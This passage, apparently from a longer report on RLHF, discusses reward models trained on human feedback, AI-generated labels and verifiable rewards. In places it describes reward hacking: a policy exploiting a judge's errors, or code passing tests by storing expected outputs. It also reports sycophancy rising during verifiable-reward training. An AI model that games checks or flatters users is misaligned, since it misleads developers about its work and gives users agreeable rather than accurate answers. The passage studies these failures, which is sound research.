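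In the experiment, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback chose between answers in place of people. The same model judged the final answers, so a policy that exploited its mistakes would have appeared to improve. Its choices also followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the learning algorithm assumes, but real people's choices may not. Collecting 20,000 labels from people would require more than 300 rounds in which training pauses for 64 new judgements.

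Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold gain, with a million labels matching a billion in offline RLHF. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to the measured win rates. The experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one comparison each, so the prediction for offline RLHF assumes the curve holds for 5,000 times as many labels.

### Feedback without human labels

If a model can simulate human choices well enough for an experiment, a developer can also use it to label training data. Anthropic trained Claude 2's reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and an AI model's judgements of harmlessness. AI labels are cheap enough that a developer could keep collecting them for the policy's latest answers throughout training.

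The developer can also give an AI judge an explicit standard. When Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a request for truthfulness, Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers than it did without the request, but it still did much worse than a perfect judge would have.

AI feedback measures how well an answer fits the judge's instructions and what the judge has already learned about people, rather than how people react to the answer. If users would object to something that neither covers, more AI labels can't reveal it. This gap resembles the one between the gold judge and real people, and a developer can detect it only by asking people again.

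Verifiable rewards need no judge, and developers can use them to label intermediate steps without human work. Hou and colleagues had a model finish each partial solution several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. A reward model trained on these labels was better at choosing solutions to mathematics problems. Its results were inconsistent on science questions and programming, for which it had no step labels.

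A check is still a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a program can pass every test by storing the expected outputs. Even a perfect check of the final answer doesn't measure whether the explanation is clear, whether the user asked the right question, or whether the reply flatters them. Yang and colleagues tested Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which went through a stage of verifiable rewards after preference training. Sycophancy increased during that stage in five of six comparisons. The largest increase was in Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions, from 81.8% to 93.5%. The comparison doesn't show what caused the increase.
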